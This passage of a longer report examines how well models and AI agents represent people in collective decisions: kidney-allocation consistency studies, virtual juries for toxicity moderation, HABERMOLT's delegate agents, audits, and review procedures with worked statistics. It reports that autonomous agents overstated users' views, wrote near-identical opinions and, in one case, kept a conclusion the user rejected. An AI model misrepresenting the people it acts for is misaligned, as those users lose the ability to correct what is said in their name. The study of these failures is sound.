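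During the interviews, four of the 20 participants also reversed an earlier opinion about whether some fact was relevant, and six were unsure of their judgments. One had said that a patient's ability to work shouldn't matter, but was troubled by it in an actual comparison, seeing it as a sign of the patient's quality of life, so a model trained on the first opinion would have been out of date by the end of the interview.

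### People who disagree with themselves

Repeating the same questions gives a better measure of how stable such judgments are. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, including six pairs that appeared every time with the patients and their details in a different order. In the larger of two experiments, the researchers analyzed responses from 52 people who had answered at least half of the questions.

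When nearly everyone agreed on which patient should get the kidney, individuals gave their own usual answer at least 99 percent of the time. On three pairs that divided participants, the average fell to between 86 and 88 percent. Only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time on each of the six pairs.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain these changes. Participants were asked to confirm each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2 percent of the time. They also took longer over answers that differed from their usual ones. Changes were most common when a person's estimated priorities put the two patients close together. Some participants may have been indifferent between the two, so they might accept either prediction.

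Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session's answers and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. To see how much the models would differ even if a person never changed, they repeated the exercise with answers generated by a fixed rule:

| Models compared | Agreement, first experiment | Agreement, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, different sessions | 80.9% | 79.6% |
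| Two different people, all sessions | 75.2% | 73.4% |
| Fixed rule, different sessions | 88.3% | 88.6% |

Two models of the same person disagreed about a fifth of the time. More than half of that disagreement would have occurred even if the person had been perfectly consistent, because each model had so few answers to learn from. The remaining seven to nine percentage points suggest that people decided somewhat differently from one session to the next. Two models of the same person agreed only about six percentage points more often than models of two different people.

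A person's inconsistency limits how accurately any model can predict their choices. Suppose a person chooses patient A 86 percent of the time and B otherwise, with no pattern to the changes. The best model always predicts A and is right 86 percent of the time. More data or computing power would help only if the model could tell when the person will choose B.

Normalized accuracy takes this into account by comparing the model with the person's own consistency:

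normalized accuracy = (model's agreement with the person) / (person's agreement with themselves)

The same person's answers on two occasions match if both are A or both are B, which happens 0.86² + 0.14² = 76 percent of the time. A model that agrees with the person 70 percent of the time therefore has a normalized accuracy of 0.70 / 0.76 = 0.92. A score of 1 means the model predicts the person's answer as well as the person's own earlier answer would. Scores can exceed 1, and the model that always predicts A scores 0.86 / 0.76 = 1.13.

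Normalized accuracy is a fairer measure of the software because it doesn't penalize a model for inconsistency in the person's own answers. But it can make a prediction sound more authoritative than it is. A score near 1 could mean that the model and the person are both reliable, or that they are about equally unreliable. The score also doesn't identify which answer the person would defend after thinking about it. They may give their usual answer out of habit, and a different one when they notice something important.

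The kidney experiments had small American samples and no real patients, and toxicity ratings may be more or less stable than kidney decisions. Checking this would require a virtual jury's raters to score some comments twice. The inconsistency is still a concern, because people were least consistent about the cases that divided them, and a jury is most useful to a platform for divisive comments.

### Reaching the same outcome

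Some researchers define a good representative by its effect on the group rather than by its match with each of a person's answers. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, credit Jarrett and colleagues (2025) with a formal version of this idea, called digital representation. A software agent represents someone faithfully if the group reaches the same outcome with the agent as it would have reached with the person. In symbols, the test is whether

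outcome(agent, others) = outcome(person, others)

According to Low and colleagues, Jarrett and colleagues trained language models to stand in for people in groups seeking consensus, and found that current models could nearly meet this standard.

The definition suits collective decisions in some ways. An agent can phrase an opinion differently from the person it represents, as long as the group reaches the same decision. The test also covers the effect of taking part in a discussion, which comparing private answers would miss.

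But in a large group, one participant seldom changes the outcome. Suppose a jury of twelve votes eight to four to remove a comment, and one woman in the majority is replaced by an agent that votes to keep it. The vote becomes seven to five, and the comment is still removed. Judged by this outcome alone, the agent would seem faithful even though it voted against her view. Testing the agent in many different groups, including evenly divided ones, would reveal the error.

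Even an agent that always produced the right outcome might use arguments that the person finds embarrassing or false. The definition also does not require the person to have appointed the agent, to know what it does or to be able to stop it. It leaves out what the person would have gained from taking part, such as hearing an argument that changed her mind.

The test is also hard to check directly, because researchers need to know what would have happened if the person had participated. They can find out in a trial by having people and agents take part in comparable discussions, but once an agent replaces someone in a real decision, nobody observes the alternative. The person's own review of what the agent did is then one of the few checks left.

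### Agents that take part while their users are away

HABERMOLT, the public website that Low and colleagues built, offers such a review. Each user's AI agent interviews them, keeps notes on their views and takes part in online deliberations on their behalf. By May 2026, the site had 140 deliberations, 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

A user can direct an agent to a topic and answer questions about it before the agent joins the deliberation. The user can also set a schedule on which the agent acts alone, choosing discussions for which it judges its notes sufficient. The agent then writes a short opinion on the user's behalf, may propose a consensus statement, and ranks all the proposed statements. The site combines the rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule based on head-to-head comparisons, and recalculates the winner whenever something changes.

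Like rater-level models, these agents start from what a particular person told them, but an agent acting alone may write about a question its user has never discussed.

Low and colleagues did not measure directly whether the opinions were accurate. They compared embeddings of the opinions to see how much those within the same deliberation resembled each other. Higher scores mean greater similarity:

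| How the opinion was produced | Average similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| By the site's agents acting alone | 0.745 | 766 |
| By agents that users ran elsewhere | 0.747 | 107 |
| After an interview on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote alone began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". All but one of the agents had notes on their users that Low and colleagues counted as substantial, although the threshold was only 200 characters, or about two sentences. Agents with longer notes didn't write more distinctive opinions. If anything, their opinions were slightly more similar to the others (a correlation of 0.15).

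The most likely explanation is that agents fill gaps in their notes with the language model's usual way of answering. A platform that counted the 36 opinions as 36 people would then be counting the same tendency repeatedly. The comparison isn't conclusive, because it includes only 33 opinions based on topic interviews and users weren't randomly assigned to give those interviews. People who direct an agent to a topic may have stronger or more unusual views about it. Similar opinions can also be accurate if the users do agree.

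The evidence that users would endorse the consensus statements is even weaker. Low and colleagues used two language models to judge whether the winning statement fitted each agent's notes and opinion better than a statement written by a single model that had read all the opinions. Across ten deliberations, one judge chose the winning statement in 62 percent of the clear comparisons and the other in 93 percent. Users did not rate the statements, so these percentages are also predictions of what users would accept.

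### What users corrected

Users can edit or withdraw an opinion, or ask their agent to rewrite it. The site also sends each user a weekly email about the recent action by their agent that a language model estimates is most likely to misrepresent them.

Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only eight had ever revised one. Low and colleagues also report that 82 percent of opinions were never revised. The other 18 percent is a surprisingly large share for so few people to have revised. A few active users may account for it, or agents may have made some of the changes themselves, since they can update opinions without being asked.

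In 12 exchanges, users told their agents what was wrong with an opinion. Often the agent had stated a view too strongly. One user, for example, changed a description of AI from "essential" infrastructure to "supporting" infrastructure. Other opinions left out a second position the user also held, or used language the user would not have used. One person complained, "I don't even know what this is saying."

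Nine of the 12 exchanges ended with the user saving a new version, and in two of those the user had rewritten substantial parts by hand. In the other three, the user gave up. One of these users had cited the failure of Soviet central planning as an objection to an opinion in favor of world government. The agent revised the draft to concede the historical point but kept the conclusion.

These were mostly errors of emphasis. An accuracy test that sorts opinions into "for" and "against" would miss them. The sample can't show how common the errors were, because about half of the exchanges followed an email about actions the researchers had flagged as likely misrepresentations.

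### Why silence is weak evidence of consent

Of the 91 users, 83 did not revise their opinions, perhaps because their agents had represented them well. Some users reviewed an agent's work and approved it, so satisfaction probably explains part of the low revision rate.

Inattention is probably a larger part. The site lets agents contribute when their users are absent or even unaware of the discussion. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, write that people don't bother to check their agents when the outcome won't change anything that matters to them. They found that getting users to come back was at least as hard as representing them accurately.

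The effort of making corrections may also have discouraged users who noticed a problem. Correcting the agent's notes changes only what it writes afterward, so the user has to find and fix each past opinion separately, which is more work when the agent has written many. A user who gets a poor rewrite, like the one about central planning, may decide that another attempt isn't worth the trouble.

To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how many users read their opinions as well as how many revised them. Eight objections would mean that about 9 percent of readers were dissatisfied if all 91 users had read their opinions carefully, but 80 percent if only ten had.

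A simple calculation shows how little silence reveals when few people check. Suppose half of all users disagree with what their agents wrote, and everyone who checks and disagrees makes a correction. If one user in twenty checks, 95 percent of those who disagree stay silent, along with everyone who agrees. Among the silent users, the share who agree is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 51 percent

which is barely higher than the 50 percent at the start. If nine users in ten checked, the figure would be 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 91 percent, and silence would be fairly good evidence of agreement.

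Agreement is not the same as consent. When a club secretary sends out the minutes of a meeting and says they will stand unless someone objects by Friday, silence can count as acceptance because the members know what the minutes contain, how to object, how long they have and what the secretary will conclude if they don't reply. Objecting also takes only a short reply. HABERMOLT's users could object and received reminders, but a weekly email about one action doesn't tell them everything their agent has done.

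The raters behind a virtual jury are in a weaker position than HABERMOLT's users, who created or connected their agents and know that they exist. The people who scored comments for Kumar and colleagues may not know that anyone is predicting their votes, and they have no page where they can read the votes a platform attributes to them. A platform therefore can't treat their lack of complaints as approval.

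Low and Duys acknowledge the worry that learning a person's preferences doesn't confer a mandate to act for them. They still defend delegation for decisions that people would otherwise be left out of because including them takes too many resources, which is a fair argument for trying it. But they warn that if users never correct their agents, the agents will come to reflect the companies that built the underlying models. An unchecked agent could then make a user appear to have a voice in a decision while conveying little of what that user thinks.

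### Judging models of other people

In these studies, participants who reviewed a prediction reviewed one about themselves. The pantry director could reject a model because he knew what he had meant by his answers, and HABERMOLT's users could recognize an overstatement of their own views. In the experiment by Fulay and colleagues, some participants could move their own figure on the chart. For a group to endorse a prediction collectively, members would have to judge a verdict modeled from other members. If a platform announces that women find a comment toxic, for example, most of the women it claims to represent never supplied a rating.

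*WeBuildAI* comes closest to this situation, because participants saw graphs of each group's average model as well as their own model. Eight said they were reassured that the groups shared basic principles, such as giving more weight to poorer neighborhoods. Three were pleased to see differences. One employee had assumed that volunteers cared most about short trips, but began to question this when she saw that their models gave travel time less weight than she expected. She suggested that the staff had mainly been hearing from volunteers who complained.

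These reactions show that people can learn from models of others and sometimes welcome them. But each participant's model was part of their group's average, and participants were commenting on how the groups weighed different factors, not deciding whether their group should adopt a verdict as its own. To put that question to group members, researchers would have to include people who contributed no model.

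One volunteer's reaction suggests that people who accept a model of themselves may not accept models of others. She had worked hard on her own model and called the combined algorithm fair because many people had built it. But she trusted the nonprofit less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to the factors she cared about most. She also couldn't tell whether the other participants had been "thoughtful enough to really put the effort into their models". She still trusted the algorithm, but was glad that a person would make the final decision.

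## Proposals for checking verdicts with the represented groups

Before a platform announces what women think of a comment, it should put the verdict to women who never supplied a rating. Researchers have proposed several ways to involve people outside the original pool of raters, though some give them very little to do:

| Procedure | Who takes part | What they see | What they can change | Claim it tests |
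|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participatory audit | Members of affected groups | The system's labels on topics they choose | The contents of the audit report | Prediction, and resemblance if the auditors are not raters |
| Public sandbox | Anyone | Verdicts from alternative juries | The trial jury, but not the live one | None directly |
| Challenge to a jury's composition | People affected by a verdict | The allocation of seats and the reasons for it | The seats, if someone can enforce a ruling | Resemblance |
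| Preconditions for policy simulations | Communities in the simulation | Results and known limitations in plain language | Scenarios, measures and assumptions | Prediction and resemblance |
| Digital twin evaluation | Survey respondents | Survey questions, but no predictions | Nothing | Prediction, for whole groups |
| Correction and withdrawal | A person whom software represents | What the software wrote for them | Their own contribution | Individual endorsement |

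Only the last procedure asks people whether they accept a judgment made in their name, and few of HABERMOLT's users took up the offer.

### Audits, sandboxes and challenges

Gordon and colleagues recommend separate accuracy figures for each group and audits of jury models using "participatory methods". They don't say how such an audit would work, but IndieLabel, a tool that several of them helped to build, could serve as an example. Introduced in *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022), it lets people without technical training audit the toxicity classifier Perspective.

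*A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), explains the steps. An auditor rates about 20 comments, with extra examples near the line between toxic and nontoxic. The software then trains a model, in about 30 seconds, to predict how that person would rate a much larger set. The auditor chooses a topic, such as a family of insults, and sees where Perspective's ratings differ from their predicted ones. They read the examples, select the ones worth reporting and add notes for the developer. The whole audit takes about half an hour.

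In a study by Lam and colleagues, seventeen people tried it and identified problems that formal audits had already found, along with some that had received little attention. Perspective missed veiled forms of hate, for example, and flagged slurs that the targeted communities had reclaimed.

With a similar tool, a Black woman who had never been a rater could compare her judgments with those of a jury said to include women like her. But the tool predicts most of her ratings, much as the jury model predicts its jurors' ratings, so an apparent disagreement may only mean that the tool predicted her rating wrongly. She would have to read each comment and confirm her view before anyone treated the disagreement as evidence against the jury. For the same reason, error rates for each group should be calculated only from ratings that people gave themselves.

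*Whose Knowledge Counts?*, a 2026 paper on designing audit tools with educators in Hawai'i, notes that practitioners currently rely on crowdworking platforms to find auditors and considers this a possible weakness. Jury learning's raters came from such a platform, so auditors recruited there could share the raters' blind spots.

Gordon and colleagues also suggest a public sandbox where anyone could change a jury's seats and see how the verdict changes. Like the search for a counterfactual jury, this could reveal that a removal depended on a single seat, but it wouldn't show which jury was right. Someone who tries enough compositions can reverse many close verdicts, so an objector still has to explain why a different jury would represent the group better. An open sandbox would also help people who post abuse find wording that gets past the jury. A platform could reduce this risk by limiting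 the sandbox to a fixed set of old comments, but then users couldn't test the comment they cared about.

If a user challenged a jury's composition, the platform would have to respond. The process would resemble a Batson challenge in an American court, in which one party presents evidence that the other side removed jurors for a forbidden reason such as race, the other side gives a neutral explanation, and the judge decides whether to believe it. On a platform, a user might show that a jury judging racist comments had no Black members even though the dataset had plenty of Black raters. The practitioner would explain the choice, and someone would rule on the challenge.

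Unlike courts, platforms have no judge to rule on objections to a jury, and a practitioner who rules on objections to their own jury offers little protection. The legal rule also forbids lawyers from removing jurors because of race or sex, while jury learning assigns seats by such traits. A platform would therefore have to write its own list of forbidden reasons for choosing jurors, such as expecting them to reach the verdict it wants.

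### Conditions for simulating a population

Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, would involve people much earlier. They write about simulations in which many language-model agents imitate a population, such as the immigrants in a country. A government could use one to design better services for immigrants or to find the most effective way of driving them out. Luo and colleagues argue that no such simulation should inform an important decision unless the people it represents have taken part at three stages:

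- During design, they help to choose the scenarios, the outcomes to measure and the assumptions about behavior.
- During validation, developers compare the results with the community's own reports as well as historical records, and treat a mismatch as a failure of the model.
- Before anyone uses the results, the community receives them in plain language, with an account of what the model can't capture and a formal opportunity to contest the interpretation.

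Members of a represented group could take part in designing a virtual jury by helping to choose the seats, the threshold and the question that raters answer. The choice of question could matter a great deal, since people who find a comment toxic may still want it to stay online. If members see only the finished verdicts, they can't correct a wrong choice of question.

Luo and colleagues are especially wary of simulating marginalized groups. Historical records may reflect discriminatory policies, so a model can match them perfectly and still misrepresent the people they describe. This objection applies less to jury learning, which uses people's own ratings of comments. Luo and colleagues also warn that once a simulated result enters an official record, later decision-makers may treat it as established and calibrate new models against it. A platform could make this mistake by citing last year's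 modeled verdicts as evidence of what women believe. If developers can't validate a simulation for a group, Luo and colleagues want them to leave the group out and say so prominently.

When the community is divided, counting every mismatch as a model failure is too strict. If 60 percent of members call a comment toxic and 40 percent don't, any single verdict will contradict many of their reports. A fairer test is whether the model predicts a split of about 60 to 40.

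Luo and colleagues also want to know who commissioned the simulation, chose its scenarios and validated it, and they would bar the commissioning party from controlling the validation. Developers would keep publishing reports on how others use the simulation. Affected people could formally contest it, but the proposal doesn't specify who would rule on a challenge or whether the simulation could still be used in the meantime.

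*Toward an AI-Powered Computational Testbed for Workforce Policy* (2026) makes a less demanding proposal for simulations that predict how a restructuring would affect employees. It calls for informed consent from the employees whose data the simulation uses, and for "informed exposure", which means showing affected staff the psychological effects predicted for people in their role before the change begins. This disclosure wouldn't give them a vote on the restructuring.

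### Testing a digital twin against a survey

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organization that works on public input into AI, has proposed a test that measures only accuracy. The test, described in *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, applies to digital twins, which are language models that are supposed to answer as a particular person or group would.

The test gives a language model a group's demographic profile and some of its past survey answers. In CIP's example, the group is young urban women in the United States, of whom 70 percent find an emotional bond with a pet completely acceptable and 40 percent are neutral about bonds with fictional characters. The model then estimates what share of them would choose each answer to a question about bonds with AI chatbots, and researchers compare the estimate with the women's real answers.

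This method provides more information than persona prompting because it includes the group's recorded opinions. It also rewards a model for predicting both the majority's opinion and the size of a minority. But it predicts the opinions of groups rather than individuals, so it couldn't check whether a jury's modeled members match their raters.

The answers come from Global Dialogues, CIP's series of online deliberations. Zarinah Agnew, CIP's research director, writes that these involve people from over 70 countries every two months, and that the evaluations could reveal which communities models misrepresent. The participants don't review the predictions, so a model could score well on a group's answers without any of the group's members knowing that it was answering for them.

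A good score may not carry over to new questions either. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) examines the common practice of checking a language model against some human answers and then trusting it elsewhere. It cites a comparison with 156 published studies, where models reproduced up to 81 percent of the main effects but also produced statistically significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant among people. A test limited to known effects would have missed this.

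Results from *SimBench*, a larger benchmark that combines 20 datasets of human answers, suggest extra caution about divided groups. The best model scored 40.80 out of 100, and models had particular trouble simulating specific demographic groups. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions when people mostly agreed but worsened them when opinions varied. These results concern prompted language models, so they don't measure the accuracy of models trained on a person's ratings.

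Some evaluations that refer to communities don't consult their members. *CommunityBench* (2026) instructed three annotators to read a written profile of an online community and choose the response that fitted it better, judging by the profile alone. That can show whether a response matches the profile, but only members can say whether the profile is fair. *MatrAIx* (2026), which presents a system for simulating huge populations, says that running a simulated group doesn't remove the obligation to consult the people a product affects.

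### A review by eighty members

Suppose a forum's virtual jury finds a sarcastic post about women toxic, and the forum wants to know whether its women members endorse the verdict. It draws 80 of them at random, leaving out anyone whose ratings trained the jury. Sixty endorse the verdict, or 75 percent. With *p* for the share who endorse it and *n* for the number of reviewers, the 95 percent confidence interval is

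*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = 0.75 ± 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 80) = 0.75 ± 0.095

The true figure is therefore likely to be between about 65 and 85 percent. This range accounts only for random sampling error. If women who dislike the forum's moderation ignore the invitation, the result could be much further off.

The forum then shows another 80 women the opposite verdict, that the post is not toxic, and 44 of them (55 percent) endorse it. The two endorsement rates add up to 130 percent, but if each woman had endorsed only the verdict she believed, they would add up to no more than 100 percent, apart from sampling error.

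The simplest explanation is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever a survey presents. Suppose every woman accepts at least one verdict. Then 30 percent accept both, 45 percent accept only "toxic" and 25 percent accept only "not toxic". The 75 percent who accept "toxic" therefore include 30 percent who would have accepted either verdict. If some women reject both, the share who accept both must be larger.

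Some of those 30 percent may have good reasons. A woman might think the post is borderline and accept any decision a fair process reaches. The review should therefore ask people why they endorse a verdict and whether they would have decided the same way themselves.

The comparison also gives a better measure of support than the first figure. The verdict did 20 points better than its opposite, with a margin of about 14 points either way. The women probably prefer the verdict, but perhaps by as little as six points.

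Showing people a false verdict is mildly deceptive. The forum could tell all reviewers in advance that some verdicts have been reversed for the test, and reveal the real ones afterward.

### Judging before seeing the verdict

Reviewers should rate the comment before they see the jury's verdict, because the verdict may influence what they notice in the comment. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), three people reviewed 60 labels that a language model had given to errors in planned workflows, and all three confirmed every label. The paper calls this confirmation rather than independent agreement because the reviewers hadn't labeled the errors from scratch. All 60 labels may have been correct, but the same result could have come from reviewers deferring to the model.

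Asking for an initial rating also separates the jury's accuracy from the reviewers' acceptance of its verdict, which their later answers measure. The initial ratings show whether women outside the training data judge the post as the modeled women do, so they test both the model's predictions and how closely the modeled women resemble other women. If a woman rates the post harmless but still accepts its removal, her response counts against the jury's accuracy but supports the claim that the group endorses its verdict.

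Reviewers who give a rating before seeing the verdict may be reluctant to accept a different answer. The forum could show some reviewers the verdict without asking for a rating first. If they endorse it much more often than the others do, the order of the questions is affecting the result, and the forum should report both endorsement rates.

### Disputed comments and old approvals

One post can't represent all of a jury's decisions, so a fuller review would cover many comments, but a random selection would include few of the hardest ones. Suppose one comment in ten is disputed, because its predicted score is close to the threshold or the modeled jurors are badly split. A random sample of 500 would contain about 50 of these. If reviewers overturned 37 percent of the verdicts on them, the margin of error would be about 13 points. Reviewing 250 disputed comments would reduce it to 6 points.

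The forum must then correct for having selected so many disputed comments. Suppose reviewers overturn 37 percent of the verdicts on disputed comments and 7 percent of the others. A sample with 250 of each would give an overall rate of 22 percent. But disputed comments are only a tenth of the total, so the true rate is

0.1 × 37 + 0.9 × 7 = 10 percent

The review still needs to include some comments whose verdicts seemed certain. If the model fails to recognize a new slur, it may predict with high confidence that every juror would find it harmless, and a review limited to close cases would miss the mistake.

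Approval should also lapse after a fixed period, perhaps a year. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that people's consent to what software agents do for them can't be static, and warns that consent without a clear scope can expand indefinitely. A group's approval of a jury could expand in the same way if, for example, its members approved a composition for judging insults and the platform later used it on political satire. Approval should therefore specify the composition, the threshold, the model version and the kind of comment it covers, and end early if any of these changes.

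An approval that lasts until support is found to have fallen could outlive that support, because a small review could easily miss a decline. The forum would need about 325 reviewers each time to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 75 to 65 percent. An expiry date puts the burden of proof on the platform, rather than on members, by requiring it to show that support continues.

When members reject a verdict they once accepted, the forum should ask what has changed. Low and colleagues suggest letting users who correct their agents choose between "my agent got this wrong" and "I have changed my mind". The first answer points to a faulty model, while the second may mean that the model was accurate but is now out of date, and that the forum needs new ratings.

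### Who can answer for the group

One objection is that some groups have no one who can answer for them. A trade union has officers and a procedure for making decisions, but women as a whole have neither. Eighty reviewers can report their own opinions, and a random sample can support an estimate of what other women think, but neither is a decision by women as a group.

The platform can partly meet this objection by claiming only what it can support, such as "three-quarters of the women we asked on this forum accepted the verdict" rather than "women accept the verdict". The forum's women could also agree on a way to choose delegates who could adopt or reject a jury, though the delegates would speak only for women on the forum. Where an organization already represents part of a group, the platform can consult it, but should also ask people in the group who don't belong to it.

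A single percentage makes dissent within the group harder to see. Suppose 8 of the 80 reviewers are Black, and 3 of them endorse the verdict, along with 57 of the other 72. That is 38 percent of the Black women and 79 percent of the others. Eight people are too few to establish a difference, since the endorsement rate among all the forum's Black women could be anywhere from about 9 to 76 percent. The forum would have to invite more Black women to tell whether the overall majority hid their objection. It should also publish the dissenters' reasons, because people who agree on a verdict may disagree about the grounds for it. Stanford HAI describes a similar split over a slur for people with intellectual disabilities. Some auditors objected to the word only as an insult, while others did not want it used in their community at all.

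Repeated reviews also place a much greater burden on small groups. Imagine a forum with 2,500 women and 50 non-binary members that reviews its jury four times a year. If it asks 80 women each time, it will ask each woman about once every eight years on average. There are too few non-binary members to fill a panel of 80, so the forum might ask all of them every time. They may also be the members who already receive the most abuse and the most requests to explain it.

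Paying reviewers helps and needn't be expensive. *ModelCitizens* (2025), which collected judgments from people inside and outside targeted groups, paid annotators $16 an hour for tasks that took an average of 25 minutes. At that rate, a review by 80 people would cost about $530. But paid reviewers still give up their time and read abuse, so the forum could limit how often it contacts anyone and let small groups choose which verdicts are worth reviewing. It also needs fewer people from a small group than the usual formula suggests, because each reviewer is a larger share of the group. If 25 of the 50 non-binary members took part and 75 percent endorsed a verdict, the margin of error would be about 12 points, compared with 17 for a sample of 25 from a very large group.

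### Why keep the model if people can answer?

If a platform can ask members what they think, it may seem to have no need for a model. The answer depends on how many comments it has to judge. Suppose a platform handles 100,000 comments a month, and a real panel of twelve women would take half a minute per person to judge each one:

| | Every comment | A random sample of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual judgments | 1,200,000 | 6,000 |
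| Hours of work | 10,000 | 50 |
| Cost at $16 an hour | $160,000 | $800 |

For a forum with 20 difficult comments a month, asking people directly would cost little and work better than modeling their judgments. On a larger platform, a model could judge most comments while members of the represented groups check a sample.

The sample would show how often the jury goes wrong, but not which of the unsampled verdicts are wrong. If the panels overturned 50 of the 500 verdicts, or 10 percent, about 10,000 of the month's verdicts would probably conflict with what a real panel would have decided. Some of those conflicts would be due to chance, since two real panels can also disagree. The platform wouldn't know which other comments, roughly 9,950 of them, were affected, so the people who wrote them would still need a way to appeal.

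The model can also make the members' work go further. Hullman and colleagues describe methods that combine a small set of human answers with a larger set of predictions and use the human answers to correct the model's errors. They discuss language models in behavioral research, but the same reasoning works for a virtual jury. In its simplest form,

corrected estimate = average prediction for all comments + average of (human answer − prediction) in the sample

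Suppose the jury would remove 20 percent of the 100,000 comments. In the sample of 500, real panels remove 40 comments that the jury would keep, and keep 10 that it would remove. The net difference is 30 comments, or 6 percent of the sample, so the corrected estimate is that women would remove 26 percent of all comments. The margin of error is about 2.7 percentage points. An estimate from the panels' 500 decisions alone would have a margin of 3.8 points, and people would have to judge about 1,000 comments to match the precision of the combined method.

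This works only if the sample is random or the platform corrects for how it chose the comments. Hullman and colleagues add that the gain may be modest when people's behavior varies a lot. The method also estimates an overall result, such as how strict women would be as a group, and doesn't give anyone a reason to accept a particular verdict.

### Powers that a review can't grant

A platform can run a careful review and ignore the findings. Stanford HAI notes that if a developer refuses to cooperate, outsiders can host an audit themselves, but then have to rely on public pressure. Public pressure is sometimes enough. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) reports that some audits by ordinary users have led large technology companies to change or abandon algorithms, and others have prompted lawmakers to propose new policies. A small group with little public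 sympathy can't count on public pressure to work.

The platform can partly commit itself by announcing in advance what result would make it suspend the jury. It might promise to do so unless the lower end of the confidence interval is above 60 percent and the verdict clearly does better than its opposite. An independent organization should run the review, for the reason Luo and colleagues give, and publish the result whatever it is. But the platform could still break its promise unless someone else had the power to enforce it.

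High endorsement is evidence that members accept a jury's verdicts. Power over the jury has to come from an agreement, a rule or a law that gives it to them:

- With a veto, the group's delegates could block a jury's composition before the platform uses it.
- With a power of recall, they could stop a jury already in use without waiting for its approval to lapse.
- With a right of appeal, a person affected by a verdict could have people reconsider it and give reasons.

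In ratification, members of the represented group vote on whether to adopt a jury. Like a survey, the vote provides evidence of whether they endorse the jury, but it gives them power over the jury's use only if the platform must accept a rejection.

Raters need a separate right to withdraw, because a group's approval doesn't settle whether one person's answers may keep producing votes. In jury learning, the software can stop seating a rater immediately, but her ratings have already shaped the group embeddings and the network that predicts everyone else's votes. To remove that influence, the developer would have to retrain the model without her ratings or find a reliable way to erase their effect from the existing model. If many members of a small group withdrew, the platform might have too few raters left to fill the group's seats, and would then have to stop claiming that the jury included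 the group.

These powers can also conflict. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* raises the question of whose consent should govern effects on bystanders who never dealt with an agent. In moderation, the author of a deleted post may belong to none of the groups on the jury. Even if the forum's women ratified the jury, kept a veto and reviewed its verdicts every year, the author would have agreed to none of it. An appeal would at least let him put his case to someone who can restore the post.
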